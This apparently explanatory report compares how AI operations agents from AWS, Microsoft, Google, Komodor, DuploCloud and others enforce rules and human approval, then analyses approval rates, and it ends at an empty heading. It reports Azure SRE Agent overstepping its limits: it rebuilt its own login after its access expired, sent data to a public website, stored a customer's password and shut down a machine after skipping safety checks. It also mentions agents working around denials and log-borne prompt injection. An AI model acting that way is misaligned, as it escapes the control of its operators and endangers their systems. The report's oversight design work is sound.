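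Brooker (2026) had set out the technical reasoning in January, in *Agent Safety is a Box*. Brooker argues that prompts and training can make an agent succeed more often but cannot guarantee that it stays within limits, because companies use agents precisely for their ability to find new ways around problems. The limits should therefore sit in a "box", a layer of conventional software that decides which tools the agent can call and with what inputs. The agent can reach the outside world only through a gateway, where the software checks each call.

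In *Music To Build Agents By*, Brooker writes that the most common problem is an agent that keeps working on a task after it should have stopped. In incident response, such an agent might repeatedly restart a service because errors keep coming back. Brooker does not think hostile attacks are the main reason for enforced rules.

### Garman's arithmetic

Garman supported his case with a calculation. An error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops, he said according to ITWeb, gives a success rate of about 35%. If *p* is the chance of an error at each step and *n* the number of steps, the chance of finishing without an error is:

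(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.368

The correct figure is therefore about 37%, which doesn't change Garman's point. The formula's assumptions matter more. It assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at the next, and that a single error makes the whole task a failure.

The average error rate in every row below is still 0.1% per step, but the result ranges from 0% to 99.9%.

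| Assumption about 1,000 steps | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Every run contains exactly one error, which is fatal | 0% |
| Errors are independent and all are fatal | 36.8% |
| Errors are independent, and the agent corrects nine in ten | 90.5% |
| Errors are independent, but only ten steps can do lasting harm | 99.0% |
| One run in 1,000 goes wrong at every step, and the rest have no errors | 99.9% |

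Incident response is probably closer to the lower rows than to Garman's case. Most of an agent's steps are queries, and a failed query often wastes only a few seconds. Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that misidentifies the faulty service early will look for evidence in the wrong place and then choose the wrong repair.

The calculation also doesn't show that enforced rules work better than approval. If either rules or an approver stops half of all errors without disrupting the task, the chance of success rises to 0.9995^1000, or about 61%. Rules are much faster at this volume, since 1,000 approvals at ten seconds each would take almost three hours. But restarting a failing service may need only one approval, and the main delay there is waiting for someone to wake up and read the proposal.

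### How Greenlight works

Greenlight uses a language model to write rules and automated reasoning to check them. In automated reasoning, software works out by formal logic what must be true if certain rules and facts hold. AWS already uses it to check whether any combination of settings leaves a storage bucket open to the internet. The sequence below is based on Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.

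1. The agent starts with no access to tools or network destinations, and the team chooses which connections to allow.
2. The team selects source material, such as runbooks, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, and a language model drafts rules from it.
3. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access.
4. The team sees which scenarios and recorded calls a proposed rule would block, and decides whether to accept it.
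5. Greenlight installs the accepted rules in AWS's gateway or in Strands Box, an open-source sandbox. Each tool call goes through a check there, and a call that violates a rule does not run.
6. The team can later supply records of the agent's recent activity, from which Greenlight proposes changes for the team to review.

Suppose the online shop gives Greenlight a runbook with instructions to restart the checkout service when its memory is nearly full, and a company policy that forbids production changes during the November sales. The language model turns each document into a rule. Automated reasoning can detect that the rules conflict if memory is nearly full during the sales. It cannot determine whether a crashing checkout page is worse than a restart on the busiest day of the year, so the team has to choose.

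The gateway, not the agent, applies the finished rules, so a persuasive message hidden in a log file cannot make the agent bypass them. On its security blog, AWS gives the same reason for advising customers not to rely on a language model to enforce its own access limits.

No document was found that connects Greenlight to AWS DevOps Agent or its successor, Ops Agent. AWS presents Greenlight as a service for agents that customers build. A Help Net Security article lists Datadog among the companies adding Greenlight to their products or planning to, but does not mention Bits.

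### What the proof covers

If automated reasoning finds a way to break a rule, it returns that case as a counterexample. If there is none, the result is a proof. For a property φ, such as "the call does not change a database", the proof establishes that:

for every tool call *c* in the model: allowed(*c*) ⇒ φ(*c*)

Enforcing a rule gives a much stronger guarantee than testing, which covers only the cases that someone thought of. In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), an AWS director said that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement" instead of 99.9%. That can be true of a stated rule, but it does not mean that the agent always does the right thing.

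In an interview for Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, Shawn Bice, AWS's vice-president of AI services, said that a proof holds only for the rules and the system that the organisation has specified and modelled. He called Greenlight one tool among several. AWS claimed more in its launch post, saying that agents with Greenlight "can be trusted with even high-stakes tasks", according to TechRadar's *'It's truly unlike anything else out there today'*. A bank might prove that its agent never transfers more than $500, but the proof would not show that the agent pays the right person.

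Errors can also enter before the proof begins, when the language model turns an ordinary sentence into logic. For example, "restart only unhealthy services" can mean several things. ITWeb reports Garman as saying that mathematical logic leaves no chance of misinterpretation, but that is true only once the rule is in logical form. For a related product that uses logic to check a chatbot's answers, AWS warns in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy. In *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS claims up to 99% accuracy for this product, but only where the translation into logic is unambiguous.

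Bice's example shows how much can depend on a rule's wording. Faye (2026), in *AWS executives*, describes an airline that makes 100,000 rebookings daily. If 1% of them went wrong, as many as 1,000 people could be stuck at airports each day. In Bice's summary, Greenlight recommended a rule that no passenger be left stranded and proved that it holds. But a gateway can only block calls, so it could stop an agent from cancelling a seat before confirming a new one but could not create a seat when a storm has grounded every flight. The proven rule must therefore be narrower than Bice's summary, and Faye does not give its exact terms.

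### A permitted restart of the wrong service

Suppose the shop's checkout service has the memory leak from the earlier example, and the agent wrongly traces the problem to the inventory service, which provides the checkout page with stock information. The team has accepted a rule that lets the agent restart any production service except databases, one at a time.

The agent calls the restart tool for the inventory service. The gateway confirms that the tool is allowed, that the call names one service, and that the service is not a database. The restart runs, and for the next minute the checkout page cannot look up stock. An outage that affected some customers now affects all of them, and the leak remains. Greenlight has worked correctly, and an auditor would find no violation.

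Bice compared Greenlight's rules to the rules of chess, where the game itself determines how a piece can move. The comparison fits well, because an action that Greenlight's rules allow can still be a mistake, just as a legal chess move can lose the game.

The team could add a condition to the rule, but each one has a price.

| Added condition | Effect on the mistaken restart | What it could also prevent |
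|---|---|---|
| Restart only the service named in the alert | Blocks it, since the alert names checkout | A correct restart of inventory when inventory is causing the checkout errors |
| Restart only a service that uses over 90% of its memory | Blocks it, unless inventory is also short of memory | A restart of a service that has frozen with memory to spare |
| Ask a person first | Leaves it to the approver | A quick repair when nobody answers |

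The memory condition also needs a reliable measurement. The sample policy that Brooker published for AWS's gateway checks who is calling and whether the requested refund is below $500, using information that comes with the call. If the agent reported the memory figure itself, it could report the wrong service's figure by mistake and pass the check. No description was found of Greenlight looking up live measurements before it decides.

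Limiting repeated restarts requires checking earlier actions as well as the current one. Brooker gives the example of a rule that allows only one refund per order, but the sample policy does not enforce it because checking a single call does not reveal earlier refunds. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* confirms that the gateway's original checks evaluate each request separately, and introduces "temporal policies" that take the sequence of actions into account. The shop could use these to limit the agent to, say, two restarts an hour, but someone would still have to anticipate the dangerous sequence.

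Human approval has the same weakness. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a user can approve dozens of operations, each reasonable, without ever considering their combined effect. An engineer who sees a proposal to restart inventory might catch the mistake, but only by questioning the diagnosis behind it.

### Microsoft's case for restricting the environment

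Microsoft published its version of the argument on August 21, 2026. Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, assumes that an agent will eventually do the wrong thing, with or without an attacker. Mehta writes that people who approve every meaningful action are still operating the system "one click at a time", while approving only the plan leaves everything after it unchecked.

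The post describes four failures of Azure SRE Agent. When its access to GitHub expired, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It sent a test image to a public website to extract the text. It found a customer's password and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it. It also shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five required safety checks. The logging service had failed, and the agent relied on its memory of a similar case instead of stopping.

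Microsoft responded by moving the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent's code now runs in a small virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default. When a tool in that machine needs a credential, it receives a substitute that works for one call, one destination and one operation, much as AWS's session policies tie credentials to an approved change. Software outside the machine swaps in the real credential. Another layer limits the agent to the authority of the person who requested the work.

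These measures address the login and the image. They would not have stopped the agent from shutting down the virtual machine, because it had valid authority to do so. For such cases, Microsoft is building a guard that scores an action on what it does, what it affects, and whether current evidence supports it. Low-risk actions would proceed, while actions on critical systems or with weak evidence would wait for a person's approval. In the shop example, the guard could block the inventory restart if it found nothing in the memory graphs to implicate inventory. The guard is the only one of Microsoft's layers that examines the diagnosis, and Mehta calls it the least settled part of the design.

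Microsoft wants to keep human approval for some actions. Mehta writes that human review "remains the right boundary for irreversible, high-consequence actions". A restart would usually fall outside that category because the service comes back, even though restarting permanently erases the memory contents that could have revealed the leak.

The post also says that every change currently needs human approval and that deletions are blocked. The first statement conflicts with Microsoft's June documentation, which says autonomous plans can make changes without approval. Mehta may be describing how Microsoft runs the agent on its own systems.

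Restricting the environment works only if the restrictions cover every way to produce a blocked effect. Microsoft says it recently closed a gap that let the agent carry out a blocked action using a different tool. Greenlight depends on the same condition, because the gateway can check only the calls that pass through it.

### People still approve the rules

With Greenlight, people make fewer decisions during an incident but have to decide on the rules beforehand. They should have more time for this than an engineer approving actions at 3 a.m., though they may also have far more to read. LoanLogics, a mortgage technology company that plans to use Greenlight, wants to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. If a team spent one hour reviewing 200 drafted rules, it would have 18 seconds for each.

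A careless decision about a rule also does more damage than a careless approval. An engineer who wrongly approves the inventory restart causes one bad restart, but an overly broad rule allows that restart every time the agent repeats the mistake, until someone changes the rule.

As Help Net Security describes it, the preview in step 4 shows teams what a rule would block, so they can notice if it would prevent a useful repair. It doesn't show which harmful calls the rule would allow, so teams have to think of those themselves. Drafting rules from past behaviour makes this harder. If the agent has restarted inventory unnecessarily for months and nobody objected, those restarts will look normal in the logs, and the language model may propose a rule that permits them.

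The people who accept the rules may not have written any of them. Garman told AWS's consulting partners that customers "need your help" to set up Greenlight, and Millward cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that partners could build ready-made rule packs for regulated industries. A consultant may know the regulations better than the customer does, but is less likely to know, for example, that the customer's checkout page stops working whenever the inventory service restarts.

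## Other vendors and a comparison of defaults

Google Cloud, Komodor and DuploCloud also sell agents that can change live systems, and all three document how a person approves a change. In Google's chat panel and Komodor's one-click fixes, the agent acts with the approver's permissions, so people cannot approve a repair they could not make themselves. Dynatrace and Wazuh document their approval steps in less detail. No product documentation on approval was found for several other vendors.

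### Google Cloud: consent in the chat panel

Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's assistant for its cloud customers, can investigate failures and change resources. As of August 11, 2026, Google Cloud required the user's explicit consent for every change made through the chat panel. An engineer who lacks permission to restart a service cannot have the assistant restart it. AWS's agent, by contrast, makes changes through a separate action role, which may have more permissions than the operator who approves them.

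The assistant can also investigate alerts in the background under its own identity. According to Google Cloud's *Set up Proactive Mode* (September 7, 2026), a project administrator must turn this on and grant the identity its roles, which give read-only access to monitoring data and logs. When Google previewed the feature in April, its *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes* stated that these investigations make no changes.

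Google's audit logs record an approved change under the user's name, as if the user had made it by hand. An auditor who finds a faulty network route may therefore be unable to tell from the log entry whether an engineer or the assistant wrote the change. The logs also omit actions whose log type the customer has not enabled.

Who consents is less clear when another AI agent requests the change. Coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code can reach Gemini Cloud Assist through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call outside tools. According to Google Cloud's *MCP Reference*, as of May 14, 2026, the general-purpose tool checks for user consent before it restarts or scales anything, which Google calls a "Human-in-the-Loop" workflow. The reference also lists a separate tool, `invoke_operation`, that applies changes to Kubernetes clusters. Its description does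 not mention consent but includes an option to overwrite settings that another program manages.

By October 25, all of the assistant's write operations had to go through `invoke_operation`, which could now also delete resources, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Gemini Cloud Assist with third-party tools using MCP*. The tool works only when "Agent Actions" are enabled, but Google does not state the default. If Google adds no consent check, the only approval gate is whatever the coding tool provides.

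A customer could set the coding tool to ask before every call to `invoke_operation`. However, Google warns that it may rename or redefine these tools, and a rule that matches the old name would then stop working without an error.

Google is also testing a newer agent, Cloud Operator, in private preview. Glama's *Gemini Cloud Assist MCP server* includes a copy of Google's instructions from November 3, which describes the agent's infrastructure designs as file edits that a person can review. The copy does not specify whether the agent can change a live system.

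### Komodor: from a copied command to self-healing

Komodor sells software for running and repairing applications on Kubernetes. Its agent, Klaudia, offers fixes in several ways that differ in what the agent can run and when a person decides.

| Route | What Klaudia can run | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Copied command | Nothing | An engineer runs the command by hand |
| One-click fix | An action on Komodor's list | Before each action |
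| Administrator command | Any Kubernetes command | Before each command |
| Self-healing (beta) | Listed actions that a policy allows | When writing the policy |

Komodor's Klaudia shows the user the exact command for a one-click fix, and the user presses Run or Reject, according to the company's *One Click Remediation* (May 16, 2026). These fixes include restarts, rollbacks, changes to memory limits and taking a machine out of rotation. Klaudia presents a fix that needs several commands only as a suggestion, so users cannot approve a whole plan with one click.

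Administrators can go beyond the list and confirm any command in kubectl, the Kubernetes command-line tool. Kubectl can delete a database's storage as easily as it can restart a service, and we found no description of commands that Klaudia refuses to run for an administrator. AWS's and Microsoft's agents would refuse to delete the storage in the same situation.

Komodor's self-healing works much like a Datadog Allow guardrail. An administrator writes a policy that names a cluster, the parts of it to cover, and the allowed actions (*Self Healing*, March 17, 2026). Each cluster can have only one policy, so two policies cannot conflict over the same service. But a team that wants restarts for the checkout service and rollbacks for a reporting service in the same cluster may have to allow both actions for both services.

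One of Komodor's example policies lets Klaudia rerun any job on a production cluster. When a job fails at 3 a.m. because a machine shut down, Klaudia confirms that the cause was temporary and runs the job again. Only Klaudia's own diagnosis prevents a harmful rerun. If a job had charged half of a shop's customers before it failed, a rerun could charge them twice unless the job keeps track of its progress.

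Klaudia can also propose a fix as a pull request, but it never merges one, according to Komodor's *Klaudia <> GitHub Integration*. Komodor's *Remediation & Self-Healing* (June 6, 2026) states that nothing changes without human sign-off "unless a self-healing policy is in place". This exception therefore probably refers to changes in the live cluster, not to merging code.

### DuploCloud: approval that never expires

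DuploCloud sells a platform for setting up and running cloud infrastructure. In DuploCloud's *AI Guardrails*, as of November 23, 2026, an agent can only read until someone grants it write permission, and an engineer must then approve every change. Each ticket an agent works on has a "scope" that determines the agent's temporary credentials. An agent with a Kubernetes scope, for example, has no access to AWS.

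DuploCloud has tightened its approval rules, whereas Microsoft has loosened its defaults. DuploCloud's agents used to call outside MCP tools automatically as soon as a scope gave them access. Now an engineer must approve each call, even if the tool only reads data, and there is no "always allow" button. The engineer can see the tool's exact inputs before deciding and can give a reason for rejecting a call.

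Shell commands follow looser rules, because customers can define patterns of commands that the software approves or rejects automatically. DuploCloud writes that its agents take no autonomous action on infrastructure, but that is true only if no auto-approve pattern matches a command that changes the infrastructure. An overly broad pattern meant for commands that list Kubernetes services might also match one that deletes them.

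In DuploCloud, a request to call an MCP tool stays open until someone acts on it, as an Elastic request does by default, and the call then resumes with its original inputs. For example, the agent might ask on Friday to return the checkout service to release 41. If nobody answers, the team may have fixed the leak and moved on to release 43 by Monday. If an engineer clearing old tickets then approves the request, the service goes back to release 41 and the leak may return. DuploCloud doesn't mention a check for whether the system has changed since the request was made. Komodor's Run button has a similar weakness, because it stays active even after Klaudia has made a newer suggestion.

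DuploCloud also lets customers write "skills", which set out security policies and restrictions for the agent. The company describes them as explicit instructions that do not depend on the model's judgement. But it adds them to the agent's system prompt (the standing text that a language model receives with each task), and the model may fail to follow them.

### Dynatrace and Wazuh: gates that depend on configuration

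According to Dynatrace's documentation, its SRE Agent adds a diagnosis and suggested repairs to the record of a problem. Changes are made through workflows, which are sequences of steps that can also operate Kubernetes or AWS. Customers can include an approval step in a workflow, and a workflow without one presumably makes its changes without approval.

Dynatrace also connects to the agents from Microsoft and AWS. Dynatrace says that once someone approves a repair, those agents can trigger it through a Dynatrace workflow or through the cloud's own operations. The choice could affect which safeguards apply. AWS's session policy limits the credentials that AWS issues to its agent, so it would probably not limit a workflow that runs with Dynatrace's credentials.

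Wazuh, a security-monitoring company, documents an agent in its Vesper product. According to *Changes and approvals*, each environment has its own mode. When the agent proposes a change in an environment set to Manual, its run pauses until an administrator approves or dismisses the proposal. A customer could presumably keep production in Manual and give the agent more freedom in a test environment, which Microsoft's shared approval settings for AWS accounts do not allow. Wazuh's log also records the mode in force at the time of the request, so administrators can still see why a command ran without an approver if the mode later changes.

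### Vendors with little or no documentation

For some vendors, the only descriptions found are promotional. OpsPilot's *Coworker Modes* describes three modes for OpsPilot, a monitoring product from Intergral. In Reactive mode the agent answers questions, and in Active mode it also watches for problems and recommends repairs. In Autonomous mode it carries out runbooks that the team has approved for particular fault patterns. For example, a team might know 40 patterns and allow autonomous repair for eight.

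OpsPilot recommends autonomy for a pattern once the same repair has worked repeatedly, but gives the threshold as four or more times in one place and five to eight in another. Neither is strong evidence. If a repair works 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of success every time is:

0.8^4 ≈ 41% for four attempts, and 0.8^8 ≈ 17% for eight

Counting repairs also favours faults that keep coming back. Restarting the leaking checkout service works for a few hours each time but never removes the leak, so the restart would be repeated often and reach the threshold quickly. OpsPilot requires a repair to last but does not specify how long.

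New Relic renamed its SRE Agent to Autopilot. According to its usage guide as of November 18, 2026, New Relic keeps a human in the loop "for certain decision making" and offers configurable permissions for automated tasks. The guide does not list which decisions need a person or describe any changes to a customer's infrastructure. However, New Relic's *AI Reliability* product page advertises "approved runbook actions with human confirmation", so some write actions may exist.

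NeuBird AI (2026) wrote in August that its agent keeps a human in the approval step, but we found no technical description. We also found none for Resolve AI, two years after it launched with claims about autonomous repair.

This comparison excludes ServiceNow, Splunk, Cleric, Traversal, incident.io and Rootly because their documentation was not examined. Arvo AI writes that incident.io and Rootly require human approval for repairs, but it competes with them and presents its own agent, Aurora, as an open-source alternative. Aurora prepares suggestions or draft pull requests, and customers can read the code that controls when it asks a person.

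### The defaults side by side

The dates in the table are those of each row's source documents. "None found" means no documented case was found, but one may exist.

| Product and date | Default for write actions | Unit of approval | Who may approve | Needs no approval | Refused even if approved | What is logged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent, June–Nov. 2026 | New plans and tasks are autonomous, but the agent starts with read access | Mode of each plan or task; in review mode, each proposal | SRE Agent Administrators | Permitted writes in autonomous mode; calls under an allow rule; emails | Deletions, Key Vault commands, changes to read-only resources | At least each hook that overrides a deny rule |
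| AWS DevOps Agent, Aug.–Oct. 2026 | Off; once on, waits for approval | Operation | The operator, including the one who asked | No AWS writes found | Deletions, changes to permissions boundaries, passing roles, unlisted operations | Approvals, with the operator's identity |
| Datadog Bits, Nov. 2026 | Blocked until a guardrail covers the action | Rule, or operation if the rule requires approval | Authorised users | Actions under an Allow guardrail (preview) | Actions that no guardrail covers | Action, times, guardrail, initiator, cause |
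| PagerDuty Paige, Oct. 2026 | Recommends a workflow and waits | Runbook | Responders | Adding incident notes | A second run of a recommended workflow in one incident | Workflow run, in the incident timeline |
| Elastic workflows, undated | Set by the workflow's author | Runbook | A reviewer who answers the form or uses the API | Workflows without an approval step | None found | Evidence, decision and result, in the sample |
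| Google Cloud Gemini Cloud Assist, April–Oct. 2026 | Asks for consent in chat; default for outside tools not stated | Operation | The user in the chat | None found in chat; unclear for outside tools | None found | Action, under the user's or the agent's identity |
| Komodor Klaudia, March–June 2026 | Waits for a click | Operation, or rule for self-healing | Users with permission for the action | Actions under a self-healing policy (beta) | None found for administrators | All actions; self-healing entries link to the policy |
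| DuploCloud, Nov. 2026 | Read-only; once allowed to write, waits for approval | Operation | Engineers; no specific role stated | Shell commands that match an auto-approve pattern | Optional filter on topics such as deleting infrastructure | Request, proposals, approvals, outcomes |
| Dynatrace workflows, undated | Set by the workflow's author | Step in a workflow | Not stated | Workflows without an approval step | None found | Actions; fields not stated |
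| Wazuh Vesper, undated | Not stated | Mode of each environment; in Manual, each proposal | Administrators | Not stated | None found | Command, environment, mode, run, approver |

By default, most of these products either cannot make changes or must ask for approval first. Azure SRE Agent's defaults are unusual because a new response plan needs no approval, and only the lack of write permission prevents the agent from making changes.

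Few vendors document an operation that their agent refuses even after approval. Otherwise, preventing a disastrous repair depends on the approver's judgement and the limits on credentials. DuploCloud's optional filter can block requests to delete infrastructure, but it relies on checking the content of text sent to the language model. AWS can also refuse a change by withholding the credentials, however the request is worded.

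### What "human in the loop" means in each product

Google uses "human in the loop" for a consent check that its assistant runs before a change. New Relic uses it for some decisions but does not say which. At Elastic and Dynatrace, it means an approval step that whoever builds a workflow can include or leave out. All four vendors would tell a buyer that they keep a human in the loop, but only Google describes a check that the customer does not have to build.

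The approver may also be judging different things in each product. If the proposed fix is to raise the checkout service's memory limit, Klaudia shows the exact command, which an engineer can check against the memory graph. Paige shows the name of a workflow and a short reason for choosing it. An engineer who doesn't know the workflow would have to open it to learn how much memory it adds or whether it also restarts the service. However, someone prepared that workflow in advance, while Klaudia may have chosen the new limit minutes earlier.

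In Google's chat panel, the person who requests a change also approves it, and the same can happen with AWS's agent. Microsoft and Wazuh allow only administrators to give approval, so an on-call engineer who isn't an administrator needs one to approve the change.

The approver's permissions also limit what Klaudia's one-click fixes can change, so a junior engineer can use them only for changes they could make by hand. Datadog's one-click actions may let the same engineer make changes that their own permissions wouldn't allow.

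### Where defaults differ from the vendor's advice

Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents but preselects autonomous mode for new response plans. AWS differs from its own advice in the opposite direction. In general guidance on AI agents, AWS recommends sorting their actions by risk:

- Low-risk, reversible actions run without approval.
- Medium-risk actions run while the operator is kept informed.
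- High-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval.

AWS's guidance would normally put restarting one server in a test system in the first group, but AWS's operations agent has to ask before doing it. The guidance would put deleting a database table in the last group, where a person could approve it, but the agent refuses to do it. The guidance is for agents that customers build themselves, and AWS may be more cautious with an agent that many customers share.

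On its blog, Komodor suggests full autonomy where customers would notice little and human approval for systems that customers use. Its default matches this advice, since Klaudia waits for a click until an administrator writes a policy. However, Komodor's example policy for production jobs doesn't distinguish between the two cases. A nightly internal report and a job that charges customers' cards would both run again without approval, so a team that copies the policy should first restrict it to jobs that are safe to repeat.

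## What a record of approvals can show

Several vendors advise customers to start with human approval and to drop it for repairs that people keep approving. This treats past approvals as evidence about the agent, but a high approval rate can result from good proposals, careless reviews or both.

### Counting approvals

The approval rate is the share of decided proposals that people approve. With *A* approvals and *D* denials:

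approval rate = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

The approval rate leaves out proposals that expired or are still waiting, because no one has approved or denied them. Suppose the online shop's agent made 100 proposals last quarter. Engineers approved 57 and denied 3, 30 expired, and 10 are still waiting. The approval rate is 95%, but it would be 57% if the team counted the 40 undecided proposals.

| Treatment of unanswered proposals | Calculation | Result |
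|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 57 / 60 | 95% |
| Count expired ones as denied | 57 / 90 | 63% |
| Divide by all proposals | 57 / 100 | 57% |

Resolve AI's 2024 launch post did not mention approval, but its undated *Mitigation Actions* describes a dashboard with an approval rate, defined as the "percentage of proposals that were approved". Under this definition, the rate in the example could be 95% or 57%. The dashboard also counts rejected, pending and expired proposals separately, so customers can calculate the rate themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL)*, from the IT services company Kyndryl, says that the company's platform automatically denies requests that nobody answers in time. Unless the platform's log separates these from human denials, the rate in the example would be 63%.

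Edited proposals should be counted separately. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that some tools offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let the user attach comments or changes. Suppose the agent proposes restarting ten servers and the engineer wants to restart one. If the engineer can edit the proposal, the log shows one approval. If not, the engineer denies it and asks for a smaller restart, and the log shows one denial and one approval. The engineer makes the same judgement in both cases, but the approval rate is 100% in the first tool and 50% in the second. If engineers approved 57 of 60 proposals but edited 12 of those, they accepted only 45 of the 60 as written, or 75%.

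Repeated proposals can distort the approval rate in either direction. A Datadog patch for four clusters can produce four approvals from one judgement. An agent can also try again after a denial. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, one interviewee refused several requests and saw the agent continue with a different approach. If an engineer denies three proposals in an incident and approves the fourth, the approval rate is 25% by proposal but 100% by incident, because the incident ended in an approval. Teams should calculate both rates.

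Automatic approvals don't belong in the rate because nobody has reviewed the calls. In autonomous mode, for example, Azure SRE Agent automatically approves the calls that an ask rule flags.

### Measuring review depth

Review depth is how much checking an approver does before deciding. Most ways of measuring it can reveal that a review was superficial but cannot prove that it was careful.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
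|---|---|---|
| Decision time | A decision too fast for anyone to have read the evidence | An approver who opened the proposal and then did something else |
| Evidence opened | An approver who never looked at the memory graph | Whether the approver understood the graph |
| Edits | An approver who engaged with the details | A careful approver who found nothing to change |
| Independent checks | Faulty proposals that the approver let through | Faults that the second reviewer also overlooks |

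Decision time should start when the approver opens the proposal. If it starts when the agent sends the proposal, an engineer who sleeps for an hour and then approves it within three seconds of opening it appears to have spent an hour on the review.

An approver can also open the evidence without understanding it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a user study that measures comprehension separately from decision time. The study assigned 80 unpaid volunteers to four approval screens, and each volunteer decided on 12 proposed actions. Two of the screens contained the same facts, but one listed them by time and the other organised them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions. Comparing these two screens shows how much presentation matters.

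A team can measure how often reviewers miss faults by having a second engineer judge a sample of proposals without seeing the first reviewer's decision. It can also plant proposals that it knows to be faulty, with the software set to block them even if someone approves them. Both methods take work, but a team cannot get this information from an ordinary approval log.

### How vendors turn approvals into autonomy

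Microsoft advises customers of Azure SRE Agent to start in review mode and observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. When they find patterns "you're always approving", Microsoft recommends switching those triggers to autonomous mode. The advice gives no minimum number of proposals and doesn't include checking whether the approved repairs worked.

The switch to autonomous mode can also allow actions the team has never approved, because it applies to the whole response plan or scheduled task. Microsoft writes that the same symptom might lead its agent to restart a service in one case and scale it up in another. If a team approves ten restarts and then switches the plan to autonomous, it also allows the agent to scale up the service, an action nobody on the team has reviewed.

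According to Hsiao and colleagues, Datadog's agent, Bits, recommends a change to the guardrail after a team has approved the same class of fix several times, and someone on the team makes the change. Datadog's June overview is less clear about who removes the approval. It says teams could expand guardrails "as Bits learns from repeated approvals", which might suggest that the agent widens its own authority.

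That recommendation is itself a proposal, and the person who receives it may have approved the earlier patches without much thought. Datadog doesn't specify how many approvals count as "several". Its method has two advantages over a switch for a whole plan. The new rule can cover one type of issue within a defined scope, and each automatic repair produces a low-priority report on the cause and the fix for the team to review afterwards.

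Edge Delta, another monitoring company, plans to have its software recommend when customers should give agents more autonomy. *Introducing Guardrails* (Asan, 2026) describes five levels of autonomy, from observing to acting without approval. New accounts start at the middle level, where agents draft changes that people must apply. Customers can set a different level for each of six areas of work and preview what a new level would permit. For now, they decide on their own when to raise a level. Edge Delta already records approvals, rejections and overrides in each area, and Asan wants the software to base its recommendations on these records.

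Edge Delta groups deployments and infrastructure into one broad area, so approvals of harmless restarts could help justify a higher level that also covers risky rollbacks.

### Were the approvals informed?

The step from a record of approvals to autonomy relies on three premises:

- Reviewers knew what they were approving.
- The actions they approved were right.
- Future cases will resemble past ones.

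Evidence from AI coding tools casts doubt on whether reviewers were informed. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. If so, software that treats each approval as a sign of trust may offer more agent autonomy to the teams that check least.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, users had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, a prompt for the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. These figures come from reports of problems, so they cannot show how common uninformed approvals are overall.

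An operations agent can create the same difficulty if it gives the engineer little more than a workflow's name, as Paige does. The approval then shows only that the engineer was willing to run something with that name.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Let *b* be the share of proposals that are faulty, meaning that a well-informed engineer would refuse them. Let *d* be the share of faulty proposals that reviewers catch and deny. If reviewers never deny a good proposal, they deny a share *bd* of all proposals and approve the rest:

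approval rate = 1 − *bd*

faulty share of approved actions = *b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*)

Every row in this table has an approval rate of 97%.

| Faulty proposals (*b*) | Share caught (*d*) | Denied, per 100 proposals | Faulty among the 97 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 3 | 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 27 |

A team cannot tell from its approval rate alone which row it is in. If reviewers catch nothing, the rate is 100% however bad the proposals are.

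The middle rows are plausible, at least for ordinary users. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw permission prompts for actions that went further than the agent should have gone. Participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of 238 such actions, so *d* was about 0.6. Participants who had written their own permission policies approved 133 of the 199 that reached a prompt, so *d* was about 0.33. The paper treats this analysis as exploratory and says it does not show that the policies caused the difference. On-call engineers may do better or worse than these participants.

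Reviewers sometimes deny good proposals too, perhaps because a sensible restart would interrupt a sale. If all three denials were of good proposals, and 10 of the 100 proposals were faulty, reviewers would have approved all 10 faulty ones and the approval rate would still be 97%.

A rising approval rate can mean that the agent has improved or that reviewers are missing more faults. Suppose that 20% of proposals are faulty at first, and reviewers reject half of those and approve everything else, so the approval rate is 90%. Six months later it is 97%. The agent may have improved so that only 6% of its proposals are faulty, with reviewers still catching half. Or 20% may still be faulty, with tired reviewers catching only 15% of them. Reviewers approve 3 faulty actions per 100 proposals in the first case and 17 in the second.

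The formula also supports part of the vendors' advice. Removing approval raises the share of proposals that are faulty and run from *b*(1 − *d*) to *b*. The increase is *bd*, the share of proposals that were faulty and that reviewers had been denying. Removing approval would therefore add 3 faulty actions per 100 proposals in every row of the table, as long as the agent's proposals stay the same.

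If a team never denies a certain repair, its approval gate isn't preventing any bad repairs of that kind, and removing the gate may save time at little extra risk. But the gate may be useless either because the proposals are good or because nobody examines them. If nobody examines them, the team may have to improve its reviews or stop using the agent for that repair.

### How many approvals are enough?

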